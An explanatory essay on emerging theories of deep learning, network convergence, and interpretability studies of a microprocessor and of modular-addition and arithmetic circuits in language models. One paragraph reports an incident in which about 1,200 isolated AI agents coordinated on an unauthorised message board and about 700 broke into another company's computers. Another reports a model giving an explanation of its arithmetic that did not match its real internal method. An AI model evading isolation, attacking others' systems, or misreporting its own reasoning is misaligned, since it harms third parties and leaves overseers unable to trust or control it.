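Simon and colleagues nevertheless think a theory of deep learning is emerging, and they call it learning mechanics. During training, the data and the learning rule move a network's weights through the space of possible settings, much as forces move an object through physical space. Theorists rarely know exactly what forces act inside an animal, but a network's designers wrote its learning rule and can record every weight at every step.

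Scaling laws are part of one of their five lines of evidence. Another is that theorists can solve some simplified networks exactly. The simplest network with two layers multiplies its input by *a* and then by *b*, and has to learn that the right product is *s*. If *a* and *b* start out small and equal, and training proceeds in very small steps, their product *u* grows at the rate

rate of change of *u* = 2*u*(*s* − *u*)

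Starting from 0.01, *u* reaches half its target value after 0.75 units of time if *s* is 4, and after 2.3 units if *s* is 1. Larger networks of this type learn many such patterns in parallel, and they learn the strong ones first. Real networks also often learn simple functions before complicated ones, which may help explain why they generalise.

Theorists also study networks with infinitely many units in each layer, much as physicists explain the pressure of a gas by assuming infinitely many particles. The result depends on how much they shrink the weights of the last layer as the network widens. If they divide the weights by the square root of the width, the network fits its data while its internal representations hardly change, but if they divide by the width, it learns new representations. Small networks behave in the same two ways when an experimenter rescales their output.

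Researchers have found other simple laws besides scaling laws. Each training step subtracts the learning rate η times the slope of the loss from a weight. Suppose the loss is ½*sw*² for a single weight *w*, where *s* is the sharpness, or how steeply the loss curves. Each step then multiplies *w* by 1 − η*s*. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a sharpness of 15, the factor is −0.5, so *w* swings between positive and negative values but shrinks toward zero. With a sharpness of 25, the factor is −1.5 and the swings grow. The boundary is at 2 ÷ η, which is 20 here. When engineers train a real network on all of its data at every step, its sharpness typically climbs to about 2 ÷ η and stays there. Theorists can explain fairly well why it stays there, but they don't yet have a quantitative explanation for the climb in realistic networks.

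The fourth line of evidence is the most useful in practice. The best learning rate for a small network is usually wrong for a large one. The theory of infinitely wide networks shows how to rescale a network so that the best learning rate stays nearly the same at every width. Engineers can then find that rate on a small network, which takes less compute, and use it on a large one. The method works better than the theory can justify, since the proofs concern infinite width and real networks have finite width.

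Their last line of evidence is that different networks behave alike, which they think makes a simple explanation more likely.

Simon and colleagues cite steam engines and aircraft as precedents, because both technologies came before the theories they inspired, and those theories explained much more than engines and aeroplanes. They are right about the order, but Lenat's programs AM and Eurisko also worked before anyone understood them, and no general theory of discovery followed. Unlike Lenat, deep learning researchers do have the advantage of an agreed measure of performance, which is the loss for networks, just as Carnot had one for steam engines.

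Even a complete learning mechanics might not be a general theory of intelligence, because it starts from the equations for training a neural network. Brains may not follow those equations, and AIXI doesn't. Carnot's limit, by contrast, applies to heat engines whatever substance pushes the piston. Simon and colleagues say only that the principles of learning mechanics may help explain biological intelligence.

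Simon and colleagues also answer several objections. Some people object that decades of work have produced no theory, and others that language models are too complicated to have one. Simon and colleagues reply to the first that many of the phenomena worth explaining appeared only in the past few years, and that most sciences took decades to mature. They reply to the second that theories of small parts, such as the learning rate, are already useful. Some sceptics think the real need is for a theory of data. Simon and colleagues agree that one is necessary, which is a large concession, because no theory of learning can be complete without it and nobody knows what it would look like. Others expect AI to understand itself before people do. Simon and colleagues think breakthroughs are more likely to come from human experts working with AI, and that people who oversee AI systems will need a theory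 they can understand.

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* lists many open problems. Nobody has a general solvable model of a network that is deep and also learns complicated functions of its data. It isn't clear which measure of simplicity, if any, networks favour, or why some training methods consistently beat others on language models. The paper acknowledges that people still find most training methods by trial and error and that theory plays little part in everyday practice. Its title is therefore a forecast, and its evidence supports that forecast better for the training process than for what trained networks can do.

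### Whether different networks learn the same thing

If networks with different designs tended towards one solution, a theory could ignore many of their details. Simon and colleagues describe image generators with different designs that produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise. Huh and colleagues found in 2024 that as language models improve, their representations become more like those of networks that process images. They suggested that both kinds of network are approaching a single "Platonic" representation of the world.

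Two networks have different units, so researchers usually compare how each arranges the same inputs.

| Position | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 100 | 101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First network | cat | dog | rose | tulip | car | lorry |
| Second network | cat | dog | car | lorry | rose | tulip |

Gröger and colleagues found in 2026 that the apparent convergence between neural networks depends crucially on how it is measured. Suppose two networks both place the cat nearest to the dog, the rose nearest to the tulip, and the car nearest to the lorry. A measure based on nearest neighbours gives perfect agreement. But suppose also that the first network places animals close to flowers while the second places them close to vehicles, so that the correlation between the two sets of distances is about zero. A claim that networks are converging is therefore incomplete unless it specifies in what respect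 they are alike.

Networks may agree for reasons other than intelligence. Two networks with enough random, untrained features will represent much the same pairs of inputs as similar, because averages over many random features come out alike. Theorists have also proved, for the deep linear networks they can solve, that the training method itself can make networks develop similar representations. Most large networks use some form of backpropagation, and many share the Transformer design, so they are far from independent examples.

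Shared data could also explain the convergence. The image generators with different designs had learned from the same pictures. Language models and image networks learn from different material, but people wrote the text and took the photographs, and both record the same world. If data is the main cause, brains should converge with networks too, as they do on edge detectors, and the convergence would mainly be evidence about the world they learn from.

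Huh and colleagues' trend does little to separate the three explanations. More capable models agree more, which seems to favour intelligence as the explanation, but they are usually also larger and have seen more data, so all three explanations predict the trend. Researchers could train very different learners on the same data, and then similar learners on data from an artificial world with different regularities. If equally capable networks still agreed in the first experiment but not in the second, the data would be the more likely cause.

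### Whether current AIs are evidence about general intelligence

In *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment* (2023), Thane Ruthenis argued that we would learn little about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine at least as generally capable as a person, even from a good understanding of language models. He was answering people who had studied language models, found no sign that they secretly plotted to achieve goals, and concluded that fears about AGI were exaggerated. Ruthenis accepted the finding but concluded instead that language models were not on the way to AGI. Humans have general intelligence and do plot, and he thought humans and some human groups were the only known systems of the relevant kind. He compared studying language models to learn about AGI to studying gorilla neurology to win debates about moral philosophy.

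Ruthenis's argument depends on general intelligence being all or nothing, a view he had defended in an earlier essay, *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*. He compared it to Turing-completeness, the ability to run any program, which a machine either has or lacks. A language model told that "vulpnftj" equals −1 can work out 3 + vulpnftj, although it has probably never seen that word used as a variable. Ruthenis thought the model did this by filling a blank in a method it already had, and that it had "zero fluid intelligence", meaning it could not develop new methods after training.

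Jacob Cannell, who had compared brains and networks by their computation, replied that Ruthenis was ignoring the evidence. He saw the brain as a universal learning machine, a fairly simple design that acquires new abilities as it grows. All mammals share this design, he argued, and humans differ from other primates mainly in scale and in having a culture to learn from. GPT-4 had matched many human abilities once its training used about as much computation as a human brain has used by adulthood, which he took as the best confirmation of his view. He thought AI systems lacked only a few components, mostly for planning, and that engineers would soon add them.

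Ruthenis agreed that the brain's learning rules might be simple, but said this left open what the brain learns with them. Different designs and data lead to different procedures, and only some of these might be general. Another commenter mentioned an experiment in which mice learned some tasks faster after scientists gave them human glial cells, which support neurons. Cannell admitted he would not have predicted this. He suggested that the cells might simply speed up learning but use more energy.

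Another objection concerned Ruthenis's claim that nobody would expect a study of the digit-reading networks of about 2010 to reveal the procedures inside a language model. A commenter answered that many people studied those networks precisely because they expected similar methods to go much further, and that they were right. Ruthenis replied that researchers had learned about training and its biases from the small networks, but not which procedures a language model would end up using. He also conceded that his title was somewhat overstated. In Marr's terms, an early system can be good evidence about how learning works but poor evidence about the procedures a later system will learn.

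Ruthenis's evidence is also thin, because humans are a single example. One commenter pointed out that humans also tend to care about other people and have not destroyed the world, so generalising from humans can just as easily lead to a reassuring conclusion. The commenter argued that an analogy is reliable only when both systems share the mechanism that produces the result. For instance, engineers can use an electrical circuit to predict the motion of a spring because nearly the same equations govern both.

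Ruthenis had predicted that language models would not become agents or make outstanding discoveries, even if engineers made them 1,000 times larger. By October 2026, this prediction looked much less likely to be right. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize Foundation (September 2026) reported that OpenAI's new model had scored 62.7% on a test made of unfamiliar environments, up from a best score below 1% when the test came out in March. A system with no fluid intelligence should not do so well. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI (October 2026) published 722 manuscripts by another of its models. Many have proofs that a computer can check, although some of the others may contain errors. Proving new theorems is still far short of creating whole new fields, which is the kind of discovery Ruthenis had in mind.

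He can fairly reply that his prediction assumed the training methods of 2023, and that engineers have since trained models much more heavily to reason at length and use tools. But he had thought that making AI systems strongly goal-directed might take another breakthrough as large as the Transformer, and none seems to have been needed. If today's systems are closer to general intelligence than he expected, by his own reasoning they are also better evidence about it.

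His warning about safety has held up better. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, investigated a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the computers of the AI company Hugging Face. It reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged messages on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. It would therefore have been wrong to infer from the chatbots of 2023 that their successors would be equally harmless.

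Cannell's forecast that engineers would soon supply the missing components has held up well. But the results don't show that scale was the main cause, because the newer models also had different training and ran with better software. GPT-6 Astra's score on the same test rose from 62.7% to 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own methods for managing what the model remembers. The scores also can't confirm his belief that AI systems are like brains, because a network could pass the test with a procedure that no brain uses.

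## Taking apart a microprocessor and a network that adds

A test score doesn't reveal the procedure that produced it. To find the procedure, researchers have to look inside the system, but with a brain or a large language model they have no known correct explanation to check their findings against. Engineers know how a microprocessor works because they designed it, and the mathematics of addition is thoroughly understood. A microprocessor and a network that adds are therefore good tests of whether researchers can infer a principle from a working mechanism.

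### A chip as a laboratory animal

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied the standard methods of neuroscience to the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip that ran the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, Atari's game console. Another team had already photographed the silicon under a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors (tiny electrical switches) are connected. Jonas and Kording simulated the chip as it started up Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and treated each game as if it were an animal's behaviour. They could record every transistor at every moment, which nobody can do with the neurons of a human brain.

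Students of computer engineering learn how a microprocessor works. It fetches an instruction from memory, and a decoder turns it into signals that switch other parts on or off. These parts include registers, which hold numbers, and an arithmetic unit, which adds them. The arithmetic unit is built from logic gates, each made of a few transistors. A successful method would recover at least part of this organisation.

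Neuroscientists often work out what a part of the brain does by seeing what an animal can't do when that part is damaged. Jonas and Kording imitated this by forcing one transistor at a time to stay on and checking whether each game still drew its first frame.

| Effect of disabling one transistor | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| None of the games starts | 1,560 |
| Two games fail to start | 200 |
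| One game fails to start | 186 |
| All three games start | 1,565 |

The published counts add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors, but the pattern is clear. The third row doesn't show that the chip has Donkey Kong transistors and Space Invaders transistors, though someone who knew nothing about computers might conclude that it does. Jonas and Kording call this kind of finding "grossly misleading", because the transistors do simple jobs that any program might need. For example, a fault that affected only additions that carry a 1 from the fourth binary digit to the fifth would crash only the games that do such an addition while starting up.

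The other methods also produced results that looked like discoveries.

| Method | What it found in the chip | What engineers know |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting transistors by their connections | Several types | There is only one physical type |
| Comparing each transistor's activity with the brightness of the latest pixel | A few strongly "tuned" transistors | The ones examined have no direct role in setting brightness |
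| Averaging activity over small regions | Rhythms resembling brain waves | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Testing whether one region's past activity helps predict another's | Some correct links, such as registers affecting the accumulator (which holds results) | In Pitfall, the method missed the accumulator's effect on the registers |
| Reducing all the activity to six patterns | Patterns that track the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing | Both signals are real but explain little about how the chip computes |

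Some of these results are true, but nobody could combine them into the account that students learn, or tell which ones were misleading without already knowing that account. Each game used many of the chip's functions at once, so damage to one function was hard to interpret. The methods also didn't test for parts made of smaller parts. Jonas and Kording thought a better theory would have been the most obvious help, since someone who knew that processors contain adders could have searched for one.

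### Whether a designed chip is a fair test

A brain differs from a chip in ways that affect these methods. Neurons are noisy and work in parallel, each has far more inputs than a transistor, and they evolved without a plan. A large brain can also lose single neurons without obvious harm, whereas disabling a single transistor stopped all three games in 44% of cases. Neuroscientists therefore usually damage whole areas, and damaging a large part of a game console, such as its graphics chip, might well separate its functions better than disabling single transistors did.

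The chip also stores its abilities differently from a brain. Donkey Kong is a program in memory, and the chip's wiring is the same whichever game it runs. Animals store much of what they learn in the connections between their neurons, so damage to those connections could remove one skill and leave another intact. A search for the neurons behind a particular skill might therefore succeed, even though a search for Donkey Kong transistors was bound to fail.

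Jonas and Kording themselves raised the problem that processors are designed and brains evolved, and they warned against generalising freely from processors to brains. But they pointed out that many of the differences make the chip easier to study. It is small and behaves the same way every time, and experimenters can change anything in it. So they saw little reason to expect the methods to work better on a brain.

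The objection is strongest for the damage experiments and weaker for the rhythms and correlations, because those results were much the same in the chip as in brains. If a method finds rhythms in a system where they serve no purpose, then finding them in a brain is only weak evidence that they serve a purpose there. The brain's rhythms may still be useful, but neuroscientists need some further reason to think so.

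### A network that adds by rotating

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, had much more success with a small Transformer trained on addition modulo 113. Modular addition works like a clock. Four hours after 10 o'clock it is 2 o'clock, so 10 + 4 = 2 modulo 12. The researchers trained the network to add numbers from 0 to 112 this way, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. They did not program it with a method for adding or label the symbols as numbers.

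The network turned out to add by rotating around a circle. Here is the method for 5 + 4 modulo 7, where the answer is 2:

1. Place the numbers 0 to 6 at equal steps of about 51.4° around a circle. Then 5 is at 257.1° and 4 is at 205.7°. Store each number as the cosine and sine of its angle.
2. Combine the two with the rule cos(*A* + *B*) = cos *A* cos *B* − sin *A* sin *B*. This gives (−0.22 × −0.90) − (−0.97 × −0.43) ≈ −0.22, which is the cosine of 102.9°, the position of 2. A similar rule gives the sine.
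3. Score every possible answer by the cosine of the angle between its position and the combined one, and choose the highest score.

The correct answer always scores 1, but its neighbours on the circle score almost as high. The network therefore uses several circles, on which the numbers go round in steps of different sizes, and adds up the scores.

| Possible answer | Score with steps of 51.4° | Score with steps of 102.9° | Total |
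|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| **2** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **2.00** |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

One circle gives the right answer a lead of 0.38, and two give a lead of 1.60. With 113 numbers, a single circle's lead would be only about 0.0015, so extra circles matter much more. Nanda and colleagues' main network used five circles.

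### How they tested the finding

Nanda and colleagues first noticed that the network's weights and activity rose and fell at only a few frequencies as the input numbers increased. Each frequency corresponds to a circle with its own step size. They then fitted the network's scores with a sum of five cosines, one for each circle, which explained 95% of the variation.

Some of the chip's transistors also fitted a pattern that had nothing to do with their job, so a good fit isn't enough. Nanda and colleagues tested the network by changing it. Removing any one of the five frequencies from its output made its predictions much worse. Keeping those frequencies and removing nearly everything else cut its loss by 70%, so the rest had only been making the predictions worse. Blocking the sines and cosines of all five circles raised the loss to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 it would get by giving every answer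 equal probability.

They also replaced the activity of 433 of the network's 512 hidden units with simple formulas made of sines and cosines. The loss rose by only 3%, and the network was as accurate as before. Jonas and Kording had mentioned a demanding standard for understanding part of a brain, which is to describe it so well that an artificial part could replace it. Most of this network comes close to that standard.

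The explanation also helped with a puzzle about training. The network soon got all its training pairs right but did badly on new pairs until about 10,000 passes through the data, when it quickly became almost perfect. Researchers call this delayed success grokking. Nanda and colleagues tracked the five frequencies and found that the circles had been developing gradually since about pass 1,400. The sudden improvement came later, as a penalty on large weights removed the memorised answers. The team still couldn't predict when the improvement would come.

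### Clocks and pizzas

A few months later, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found that very similar networks can learn to add in another way. They called the earlier method the Clock and the new one the Pizza. In the Pizza, a network also puts the numbers on a circle, but then takes the point halfway between the two it has to add.

The halfway point is useful because pairs with the same sum have halfway points on the same line through the centre. In the modulo 7 example, 1 + 1, 0 + 2 and 5 + 4 all add up to 2. Their halfway points lie at 51.4°, 51.4° and 231.4°, so the third is on the same line as the first two, directly opposite them. To find the sum, the network only has to work out which line the point is nearest to, much like finding which slice of a pizza it falls in.

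This method works less well for numbers that are far apart on the circle. The pair 6 + 3 also adds up to 2, but 6 and 3 are almost opposite each other. Their halfway point is only 0.22 of the way from the centre to the edge, where the lines are close together and easy to confuse. A network using the Pizza should therefore be less confident about such pairs, while a network using the Clock should not. Zhong and colleagues found this difference between two networks trained on addition modulo 59. In one of them, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the scores from each circle, and the Clock formula about 75%. This network got 33% of sums right with only one of its circles and 91% with three, because pairs that are opposite on one circle usually aren't opposite on another.

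Which method a network learns depends on details of its design. The Clock requires multiplying one number's position by the other's, which a Transformer can do with attention, the part that decides how much each input affects the others. The Pizza mainly requires dropping minus signs, which ordinary units do easily. When Zhong and colleagues gradually reduced the influence of attention, the networks switched from the Clock to the Pizza. Wider networks switched sooner, and some used both methods at once.

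Many networks used neither. Only 34% of the one-layer Transformers, and 6 to 12% of those with two to four layers, arranged the numbers regularly enough to count as circular. Zhong and colleagues left the rest for later study. Nanda and colleagues had checked their result on several designs and random starting points, and it was correct for the networks they trained. But the conclusion that neural networks in general add by rotation would have been wrong for most of Zhong's.

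### Looking for what the methods share

The Clock and the Pizza may be two versions of a more general method. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) compares both to the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem implies that the remainders after division by 3 and by 4 determine any whole number from 0 to 11, as in the corridor example with grid cells. A prime number such as 113 has no factors to use in this way. McCracken and colleagues argue that each frequency instead narrows the answer down to a group of numbers close together on one circle, and that only the right answer belongs to all the groups.

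Their theory implies that the number of frequencies a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. They confirmed this for Clock networks, Pizza networks and simpler ones over a wide range of moduli. The simplest design, which has one hidden layer and no learned representation of its inputs, is an exception because it uses every possible frequency. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) also found a small set of frequencies in recurrent networks. In Marr's terms, the networks might share a general procedure but carry it out differently. The shared description omits much of how each method works, but it led to a prediction that could have been wrong.

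An earlier attempt to generalise was less successful. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extended Nanda's analysis to other operations, including combining two ways of reordering a list, and proposed one method for all of them. According to McCracken and colleagues, another group later took apart networks trained in the same way on the list task and found a different method. Both groups could inspect every weight, yet they reached different conclusions.

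### How language models do arithmetic

Engineers trained the small networks only to add. Language models learn arithmetic along with everything else in their training text, and researchers disagree about how the models do it.

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) studied how four models, including GPT-J and Llama3-8B, add, subtract, multiply and divide. In Llama3-8B, about 200 units per layer in the second half of the model were enough for most of its arithmetic. Most of these units followed simple rules. For example, one responded to subtractions whose answer is between 150 and 180, so it made the answer 158 slightly more likely for 226 − 68. Others responded when a number was even or when the answer fit some other pattern. No single rule is enough to find the answer, but many rules together usually favour the right one. The paper calls this a "bag of heuristics".

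They tested the idea by switching off all the units that followed a given rule. Accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on problems where the rule applied, and by less on other problems. In another model, they switched off 25 units per layer whose rules applied to the problem, and the model got almost every answer wrong.

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) instead found something like the Clock in GPT-J and two other models. They describe each number's representation as a helix, which combines a straight line with circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. To add 27 and 48, a model could use the circle of 10 to find that the answer ends in 5 and the circle of 100 to estimate its size.

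To test this, they gave a model a sum such as 61 + 48 but replaced its internal representation of 61 with the one their helix formula predicts for 27. This shifted the model's output towards 75, the sum of 27 and 48. On average, the formula had 86% of the effect of the model's real representation of the number and did better than a general statistical summary of the same size. In GPT-J, it seemed that layers 14 to 18 built the helix for the answer and later layers turned it into a word.

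The two accounts conflict less than their titles suggest. A unit that responds to even numbers is a heuristic in Nikankin's sense, but it could get its information from a circle that repeats every 2 numbers. Nikankin and colleagues accept that such repeating patterns exist but consider them only part of the explanation. The two groups also asked somewhat different questions, because the helix is mainly an account of addition. It did worse than the statistical summary at explaining how GPT-J multiplies by 1.5 or does whole-number division.

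The two groups do disagree about whether a model first works out the sum as a position on the helix and then reads off the answer, or whether many separate rules push it towards the answer directly. The evidence so far can't settle this. Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't isolate the step that combines the two numbers, and they allow that the Clock may be one of several methods a model uses at once. GPT-J gets only 80.5% of sums right when adding numbers below 100, so if it uses the Clock, it uses it imperfectly. Each group also had to choose which patterns to look for. Nikankin and colleagues defined their rules after looking at the units' activity, and Kantamneni and Tegmark included the circle of 100 partly because people count in tens.

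In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 using two pathways. One estimates the size of the answer, the other works out its last digit, and together they give 95. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described carrying the 1, as schoolchildren do, so its explanation did not reveal the method that the researchers found by examining its internals.

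### Why the adding network was easier to understand

Nanda and colleagues had complete access to their network and could test any explanation by changing the network. Jonas and Kording had the same advantages with the chip, so those advantages can't be enough on their own. The methods of neuroscience lacked a way to tell which parts belonged together. An experimenter learns little from damaging one transistor if the meaningful unit is an adder. Nanda and colleagues removed whole frequencies, which are spread over many weights. They could do this only because they recognised sines and cosines and knew how to add angles with them.

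This knowledge doesn't carry over easily to other tasks. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) notes that other modular operations are harder to analyse exactly, because some have no known procedure to compare the network with. *A Toy Model of Universality* points out that the frequencies are specific to modular addition. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) goes further than the earlier studies by explaining why training produces these frequencies, but again for a task whose mathematics was already well understood.

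The Pizza is some evidence that researchers can also find a method they didn't know about. Nobody had described it before Zhong and colleagues found it in a network. But they already knew about the circles, so they could ask what else a network might do with them. Without circles to start from, they didn't work out how the other networks added, even though those networks were just as small and open to inspection.
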